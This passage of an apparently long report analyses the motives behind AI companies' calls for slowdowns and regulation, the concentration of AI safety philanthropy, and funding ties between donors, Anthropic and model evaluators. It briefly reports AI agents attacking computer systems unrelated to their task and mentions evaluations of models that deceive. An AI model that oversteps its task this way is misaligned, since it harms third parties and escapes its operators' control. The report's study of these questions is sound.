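| Rules that burden rivals | Proposals that cost small competitors more than the company making them |
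| Protection against liability | Specific warnings to customers, and rules under which compliance is a defence in court |

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of the Axios column, he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggests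 letting the government block training or releases. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expressed worry about them in a private email that same year. This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive for what they say now, because a person can sincerely hold a belief and still choose when to voice it.

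Costly action would be better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company funded interpretability research for about four years when it had no commercial value, and published all of it. But in his November essay he says many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. When one researcher can command $250 million, a reputation that attracts staff is worth a great deal, so the interpretability team may have paid for itself long before anyone could sell its results.

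Supporters of the marketing explanation point to timing, but a company that often launches products, raises money and issues warnings will sometimes do two of these in the same week by chance. Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares and two months after declining to release a model called Mythos because it was too good at finding flaws in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Announcing that a model is too capable to release also advertises it. But if a company has six launches or funding events a year, and a warning looks suspicious when it comes in the week before or after one, those periods cover 12 weeks of the year. A warning on a random date then has a 23% chance of looking suspicious, and the chance that at least one of five warnings does is 1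 − 0.77⁵, or 73%. A fair test would list every warning, launch and funding event over several years and check whether warnings fall near the other events more often than chance would predict.

The content of the warnings is mixed evidence about companies' motives. A company interested only in sales would presumably keep quiet about agents that attack strangers' computers. But the main example in Amodei's September essay was a rival's failure, although he added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

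If the warnings are marketing, they have worked badly in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that politicians have come to see AI leaders as a liability, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes how the September warnings met with inaction. But marketing is aimed at investors and customers, who may have reacted differently.

The liability explanation has a precedent in tobacco. American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, and manufacturers later used the federal labelling law to defeat some claims that they had failed to warn smokers. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic gives much less protection, because a customer can't learn from it what to avoid. It could also help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. Warnings in a share prospectus are weak evidence of sincerity, because the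 law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

Companies concerned about liability might warn freely about AI risk in general but say little about particular accidents. OpenAI's conduct in one case fits this pattern. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, under the European Union's AI Act. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly responsible. Counting how often companies report incidents once the rules are clear would be a better test of their openness than reading their essays.

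Sincere concern is especially hard to separate from self-interest at Anthropic because of how the company justifies building AI. Lawfare quotes the company describing its work on a dangerous technology as "a calculated bet" that careful developers should be at the frontier. Amodei adds that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead of them. If so, almost anything that makes Anthropic richer also serves its mission, and observers can tell which of the two its leaders cared about only from decisions that helped one and hurt the other.

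### The capture charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but here it means that a large company is asking for rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Noah (2026) expresses a similar suspicion from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

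If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. Such a rule can entrench large companies even if its author never thought about competition. It can also be worth having. Drug trials, for example, keep small firms out of the market, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

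Much therefore depends on who has to comply. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. A rough calculation supports his warning. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Sacks also has a conflict of interest, because he invests in start-ups and would gain from a high threshold, but anyone can check the calculation.

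Anthropic's framework would reduce the problem somewhat. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with tests of what a model can do. Developers above the thresholds would have to publish a risk report every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic would have to meet these requirements too, and it has supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that also bind it. A company that only wanted to burden rivals would have looked for rules it could escape, though Anthropic might still accept rules that hurt its rivals more.

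The effect of the proposed 60- to 90-day wait depends on how the rule is drafted. If the leading company is 120 days ahead of the next and only the leader has to wait 75 days, its lead shrinks to 45 days. If both have to wait, the lead stays at 120 days, and the rule protects the leader from a rival that might have caught up by moving faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was already winning the race, and preparing to sell shares, when it asked everyone to slow down. That is a fair reason to read the details closely, but weak evidence that slowing down would be a mistake.

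Sacks has a simpler proposal, that the companies slow down by themselves. In September he told Amodei to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He would rely on product liability instead of official approval to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has acted alone on part of its plan by bringing in embedded evaluators. But it has not unilaterally given up the race, and Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere company might refuse to slow down alone because a less careful one would overtake it, but a company that cared only about its lead would refuse for the same reason, so the refusal is weak evidence of motive.

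The concessions a company offers are more revealing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. Amodei's suggestion that the government could block training or releases would restrict the companies far more. Both companies would gain from rules that keep newcomers out, so that shared interest can't explain why one proposed a much stricter rule.

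Federal law could also remove rules that the companies dislike. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would override state rules on the safety functions it covers but leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. This is weak evidence against the liability explanation, because state law would still cover many of the harms users might sue over.

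### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI down. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may pay the same price for worse chatbots. American courts generally require more proof of an agreement than similar public statements, since competitors can reach the same opinion independently.

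The suit adds a fifth explanation, that the companies want to save money. For example, two companies might each spend an extra $10 billion a year on faster training, mainly to take customers from each other. If both agreed to stop, each would keep its customers and save $10 billion. They would want this deal even if they thought AI was perfectly safe, and at least as much if they thought it was dangerous.

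The companies were open about their interest in coordinating. Amodei's September essay said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. Some politicians wanted the companies to go further. Two weeks before the suit, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint plan for slowing down that third parties could verify.

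Verification can help distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, but cartel members also want to check that the others are keeping their promises. They would not want an outsider to tell the public what the companies did with the time and money they saved. The evaluators' freedom to publish therefore matters more than their on-site access.

The suit's allegations are so far unproven, and the public statements it relies on fit every explanation above. The suit may be most useful to researchers if it reaches discovery, when the plaintiffs could demand the messages in which executives discussed why and when to call for a slowdown. Messages about failed safety tests would be evidence of sincere concern, while messages about the share sale or the cost of training would be evidence of a commercial motive. Researchers would need the full set, because the plaintiffs would choose which messages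 to show the court.

### Five questions about Anthropic's campaign for a law

Anthropic stands to gain from rules that preserve its lead and could lose from rules that delay its products. It also controls much of what legislators can learn about its models, though embedded evaluators would weaken that control if they could report freely. Its framework would limit its own power to choose evaluators. The Decoder describes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

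Nobody has yet measured whether policy proposals vary with their proposers' commercial interests. Researchers could collect proposals from large AI companies, start-ups, investors and groups without company money, remove the names, and have coders record who would have to comply, what it would cost and who could block a release. If large companies consistently favoured lower thresholds than groups with similar views of the danger, that would be grade 2 evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. The evidence is now grade 1, because critics have shown that Anthropic could benefit from its proposals, but not that the benefit shaped them.

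Disclosure is easy to judge for Amodei's essays, which he publishes under his own name as the head of a company. It is harder to judge for a bill, because lawmakers don't have to say who drafted each clause. If the bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic becomes public, researchers could compare it line by line with the company's framework, as Kearns and colleagues did with the sugar industry's report. They could use other groups' proposals as a baseline. A large overlap would show that Anthropic influenced the text. To support the charge of capture, the copied lines would also have to include terms that favour Anthropic and that independent experts would have left out.

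## Philanthropy and the AI safety field

Many of the groups that want governments to restrain AI companies depend on donations, and most of that money comes from a few donors. Several of these donors also invested in Anthropic. Critics say a few billionaires are paying to frighten the public, while the donors say they are paying for work that companies and governments neglect. Anyone judging these accounts first has to establish who gave how much to whom.

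### Tracing donations

Large donors publish many of their grants, and American charities file tax returns that anyone can read. A researcher can combine these sources in four steps:

1. Copy every relevant grant from the funders' databases, with its date, amount, recipient and purpose.
2. Find the tax return of whoever paid. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for later. Other charities list their larger grants on a schedule to Form 990.
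3. Match the two lists, then check the recipients' own announcements for grants that appear in neither.
4. Mark every recipient that passes money on to others, so that no dollar counts twice.

A tax return and a grant database may name different funders for the same grant. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna chairs, according to Stanford PACS. One grant can therefore appear both in Coefficient's database and on Good Ventures' return. If a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice, the return names the charity instead of the donor. Returns also arrive late, often almost a year after the period they cover.

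Grant databases can also be incomplete. According to the November 2026 edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the two Coefficient funds that cover AI listed 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026 so far. Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

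Missing grants make a total too small. Three common errors usually make it too large:

| Error | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting both a pooled fund and its donors | Dustin Moskovitz is supplying $29M of the $63M in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round | Counts $29M twice if his giving also appears separately |
| Mixing pledges with payments | The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130M in grants, but had published no list by November | Counts money that may not have moved |
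| Counting a whole organisation as AI work | Coefficient gave about $1B to all causes in 2025, of which $351M was for AI safety | Nearly triples the figure |

The third error matters less for funds that specialise. About $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The error could soon matter more for Coefficient. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

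Double counting gets worse as money passes through more intermediaries. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a pooled fund, which gives $8 million to a smaller fund, which gives $6 million to researchers. The three grants add up to $24 million, but the donor gave only $10 million and researchers received only $6 million.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, has spent years cataloguing the donors and organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Her October 2026 map shows about $2.88 billion in funding, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

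The percentage looks about right. According to the bulletin, Coefficient supplied $409 million of roughly $566 million in 2025, or 72%. Its share is expected to fall to 54% of about $1.85 billion in 2026 because other donors' giving is growing even faster.

The dollar total is harder to confirm. If 71% of it came from Coefficient, Coefficient's share is about $2.04 billion. Coefficient's own figures for AI safety from 2024 to 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion, two thirds of it forecast for 2026. Grants from before 2024 could account for the remaining $500 million, but only if the map also includes nearly all of the 2026 money, with more than two months of the year left. The total therefore probably includes commitments not yet paid to grantees, or grants that Coefficient does not count as AI safety.

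Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals depended heavily on whether she counted one gift. In a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she explained that two previous summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Including it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so it made up more than half of the lower one. The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so it measures what the institute received, not what it spent on AI.

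Her totals are meant to cover donations to groups worried about existential risk, not companies' safety teams, government institutes or foundations' grants for work on AI's present harms. So they can't show whether worried donors outspend everyone else who pays for research or argument about AI.

A rival count by the Bull Moose Project, a political group, is much less careful. It reported that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's article about the report and calls that article deceptive. The Post article attributes only $611 million to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations combined, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including malaria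 and farm animals, so a count of its whole budget can reach billions even if little of the money went to AI.

Funding is concentrated even allowing for these problems. One way to measure the concentration is to square each funder's share of the money, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal funders would score 10. The bulletin's funders score 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the field's funding is about as diverse as it would be with two or three equal funders. The score overstates diversity because it treats each fund as independent, when Moskovitz also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new fund called Lightcone Commons. However, those two funds rely on panels of outside evaluators, so the decisions are less concentrated than the money.

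### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Donors' ties to AI companies are older than Anthropic. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to his lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021 and named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors it named included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The people or organisations behind four of the six largest AI safety donors of 2025 were therefore early investors in Anthropic. Macroscopic also invested in the next round, according to the EA Forum.

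Moskovitz and Tallinn also served as board observers, who attend meetings but cannot vote. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Tallinn's role, and a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) describes Moskovitz's.

Some of these investors have since given up their claim to the profits:

| Donor | Financial tie | What has happened to it |
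| --- | --- | --- |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic shares worth billions | Moved in early 2025 to a nonprofit that they have not named |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic shares | No known transfer |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Investments in Anthropic's first two large rounds | The investor is itself a nonprofit |
| Coefficient Giving | Shares in AI and biosecurity companies it funds | Go to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, under a policy announced in October 2026 |
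| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares and rights to shares | Still holds them |

Moving shares to a charity removes the donor's chance of personal profit, but it doesn't always remove the conflict of interest. If the charity spends its gains on AI safety, AI safety groups will have more money when Anthropic does well. Without its name, outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit that holds the Moskovitz stake works this way.

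Coefficient Giving's newer policy deals with this problem better, because the gains from its future AI and biosecurity investments go to a malaria charity. The stated aim is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). However, the policy applies only "by default", which allows exceptions, and it doesn't cover the older Anthropic stake.

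On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. This is only weak evidence of his independence from Anthropic. An investor who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to say it that day, but Anthropic's own chief executive was also calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are more demanding, and include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, some of which would cost Anthropic money.

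Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025. Long before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy disclosed on its web page about a 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

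That disclosure was unusually frank and let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. These are all grade 1 ties, and nobody has shown that they changed a grant or a finding.

### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That implies a combined holding of $140 billion. If the seven own equal amounts, each would keep about $4 billion in shares after honouring the pledge, and so would still have a large personal interest in the share price.

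Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. A tenth of it, spread over ten years, would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Anthropic's 5,300 employees may add more, because the company matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Forecasts for AI wealth as a whole are also easy to confuse. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate of $370 billion in total new philanthropic assets, while Pollard cites an estimate of at least $37 billion in giving each year from the same forecaster, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both figures are forecasts, not money that charities have received, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalls what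 happened to nonprofits that relied on promised grants from FTX.

Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, about $75 billion at the offering price, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The company promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. However, the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps control, and the fund would not have to file the public tax return required of charities.

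If Anthropic money comes to dominate funding for AI safety, groups that scrutinise the company could depend on its founders and staff. One writer in the effective altruism movement has proposed testing over five years whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field. This would be useful, but slow growth could also mean that donors found those groups' work weak, so researchers would have to compare groups that independent reviewers rated equally good.

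A fall in AI shares could shrink the AI safety field even without pressure from donors. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. If half of AI safety's money depended on those companies' shares, an 80% fall in their price would remove 40% of the field's income.

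### Forums, careers and prizes

Some critics worry less about conflicts of interest than about everyone in the field learning to think alike. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined this concern in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) by analysing four kinds of activity: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

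Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. In their opening example, a student who worries about the ethics of computing joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. She takes a job building language models because the community has persuaded her that this is a good way to reduce the danger, and in her spare time she reads safety papers from the same forums. They conclude that people like her carry shared values and methods into companies, universities and government. They add that grants from the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community and its influence.

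Writers who earn a reputation on these forums can end up advising donors on whom to fund. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and its evaluators include Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and several other prominent writers from the forums. Prizes involve much less money. One fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) has paid out $75,000 in prizes for existing work, so its prizes probably matter more for the attention they bring than as income.

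The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group. Cardiologists also have career advisers, conferences and prizes, and they share assumptions that outsiders find strange. To show that AI safety is unusually uniform, researchers would have to use the same questions to measure disagreement in several fields. The study also cannot show that the shared outlook is wrong.

People in the field have partly accepted the criticism. Campos, who works on AI risk, and Schiff report the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute it partly to the forum culture. But they also describe a culture that values inconvenient truths and high standards of argument, which should make dissent easier. When someone shared the study on one of the forums it describes, the few commenters complained that its opening was hard to read, and none answered its argument.

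Shared habits of thought matter most when readers treat expert opinion as evidence. Suppose *n* forecasters estimate a risk and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their forecasts provide about as much evidence as those of three independent forecasters. A hundred worried experts who all learned about AI from the same forums could therefore provide little more evidence than a few of them would, and so could a hundred unworried engineers who all learned about AI at the same company.

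### Did donors make the public distrust AI?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research to describe the network of donors. As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

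The $1 billion figure is a poor measure of funding for a publicity campaign. Roytburg describes it as money for efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, and those efforts include a great deal of technical research. The total also depends on the cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute.

A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of donations either, because China and the United States differ in their media, politics and economies. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* gives the same two percentages, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. American donations probably don't explain why the Dutch were even more doubtful than Americans.

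Comparing the timing of funding and public concern is a better test. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Coefficient's spending on AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, while concern stayed about the same. The jump in 2023 came after the release of ChatGPT, which introduced most people to the technology. It also came after a widely reported statement on extinction risk from a donor-funded group, so Pew's figures can't rule out some donor influence.

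The public also worries about different things than the donors do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. If the donors had created the distrust, more of it would probably concern extinction. Fear of extinction did spread suddenly in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned only then that AI researchers debate the odds of extinction, so earlier campaigns had evidently not reached them.

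Sacks is right that donors and the groups they fund try to change public opinion. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is spending $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). AIGSI × AISGF, a pair of groups that campaign about AI risk, openly describe targeted advertising and a chatbot designed to persuade people to take the threat seriously. They report that users moved nearly halfway towards "completely changed my mind" on a scale from 0 to 10. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because people who click on an advertisement about AI risk may be easier to persuade, and the groups don't describe any comparison with people who did not use the chatbot.

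These plans are grade 4 evidence of an intent to persuade, but they don't show an intent to deceive. Tobacco companies spread doubt about findings that their own scientists accepted. A similar charge against AI safety donors would need documents showing that they privately thought the danger was much smaller than their grantees were telling the public, and no such documents have appeared.

The effect on opinion would be fairly easy to measure. A campaign could advertise in only 20 of 40 similar cities, chosen at random, and have an independent pollster ask about trust in AI in all 40 before and after. If trust fell by five points in the cities with advertisements and by two in the others, the campaign would account for about three points. Until someone does this, Sacks has grade 1 evidence that donors caused the distrust. He also invests in AI start-ups, so he stands to gain if the public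 trusts AI more.

### The donors' defence

Donors argue that they fill a gap. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that setting guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the organisation saw enormous potential in AI and supported nonpartisan work on its risks.

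The history partly supports them. In 2017 the field was tiny and few governments were interested in it. This explains why one donor came to dominate the field without planning to control it, though that dominance may still be harmful.

They also say they want other funders to join them. Berger told an audience in July 2026 that there was "a great deal of room" for other organisations and that he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. Coefficient is recruiting donors who can give more than $250,000 a year and is expanding its advisory service for them.

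More donors would make the field less vulnerable if one withdrew, but they would not necessarily bring more independent judgement. If ten new billionaires each gave $100 million on Coefficient's advice, the same people would still choose the grants. The Astralis Foundation is closer to a real alternative. According to the bulletin, it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

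Adelstein made the separate point that it is no argument against a warning that some wealthy people agree with it. He is right, and the same applies to warnings that wealthy people dismiss.

### Five questions for the donors

Some donors have given up their gains from AI, while others still hold shares. Even a donor who owns no shares has an interest in having been right, because someone who has spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a danger would find it awkward to learn that it was small.

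The best evidence on control comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publicly withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Its funders declined to pay the remainder. The organisation that runs its grant rounds has also said it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This is grade 4 evidence that grantees can lose funding over what they say in public. It does not show that the fund punishes particular conclusions about AI risk, and a rule against inflammatory statements may well restrain the most alarming claims.

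Donors are open about selecting topics. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start AI safety organisations and lists problems for them to work on. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and an automatic filter removes proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal on bias in hiring software, for example, would be removed regardless of its quality. This is also grade 4 evidence, here of a legitimate and public intent to shape the research agenda. The risk depends on how much of the field relies on the same list.

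Nobody has measured whether the donors' grantees reach different conclusions from similar researchers without their money. Researchers could test this at funds that take applications by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Blinded coders would rate both groups' papers from before and after the decision. The two groups would be similar in quality and in their beliefs when they applied, so a difference that appeared only after the decision would be grade 3 evidence of influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended 115 grants, and far fewer of those were close decisions, so researchers would have to combine several rounds.

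Disclosure is uneven, as the gaps in Coefficient's database show. Moskovitz and Tuna could easily improve it by naming the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares. Anyone could then look up its tax returns and see whether it funds groups that are supposed to scrutinise the company.

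## Who pays the organisations that test AI models

Some donors who invested early in Anthropic also help fund the organisations that test its models. An evaluator can depend on the company it tests in several ways, including financially.

### Fees, free computing and access

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, generally asks whoever commissions an evaluation to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

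A fixed fee can still create pressure even if it doesn't depend on the findings, because evaluators want repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from one company, and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would then reduce the evaluator's expected revenue for the next year by $1.2 million.

The best evidence that this pressure can corrupt auditing comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. This is grade 3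 evidence, but the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The result may also apply less to AI evaluators, who publish under their own names and have more of a reputation to lose.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. It says it does use "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of models that the companies normally sell by the token (a short piece of text). Donors could give METR the money to buy tokens, but only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models, training records and staff. Even an evaluator with secure finances has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer if it needs this access.

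METR's finances look secure. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't rely on AI investors alone. But they also include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backers, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Other supporters are individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024. METR turns down gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but this rule doesn't cover shareholders, who may have just as much money at stake.

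### Bak-Coleman's map

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped ties of this kind across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that sets standards for independent testing. The Forum's members include METR and Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs it. Bak-Coleman also led the studies of industry ties in social media research.

Bak-Coleman's map connects the members to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism. The links include grants, investments and people's past and present jobs, and readers can trace each one to its source. For example, Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. A second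 map shows only billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman's summary is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely between all three.

He says the map is far from exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, so anyone who relies on a particular link should check its source first. If the links are accurate, they show that ties exist, which is grade 1 evidence, but not how much each tie matters. A donor who supplies 2% of an evaluator's budget and one who supplies 60% would each get a line, and so might a job that ended years ago.

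Links between organisations are also easy to find in a small field. If each of an evaluator's 20 staff had a 15% chance of having worked for an AI company or one of these charities, there would be a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that at least one of them had, even though 85% of staff at such evaluators had not. To show that the Forum's members have unusually many links, someone would have to map the same links for a dozen university laboratories that study AI.

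His summary also goes beyond what the links show, because a charity that funds an evaluator didn't necessarily create it. METR, for example, started as a project inside the Alignment Research Center and left in 2023. It says its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation.

Still, if a company's investors pay for most of its evaluators, hiring more evaluators won't add much independence.

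### The Forum's letter

The map was a response to an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, called on all frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
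2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions.
4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering findings, through lawsuits or through loss of funding.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees.

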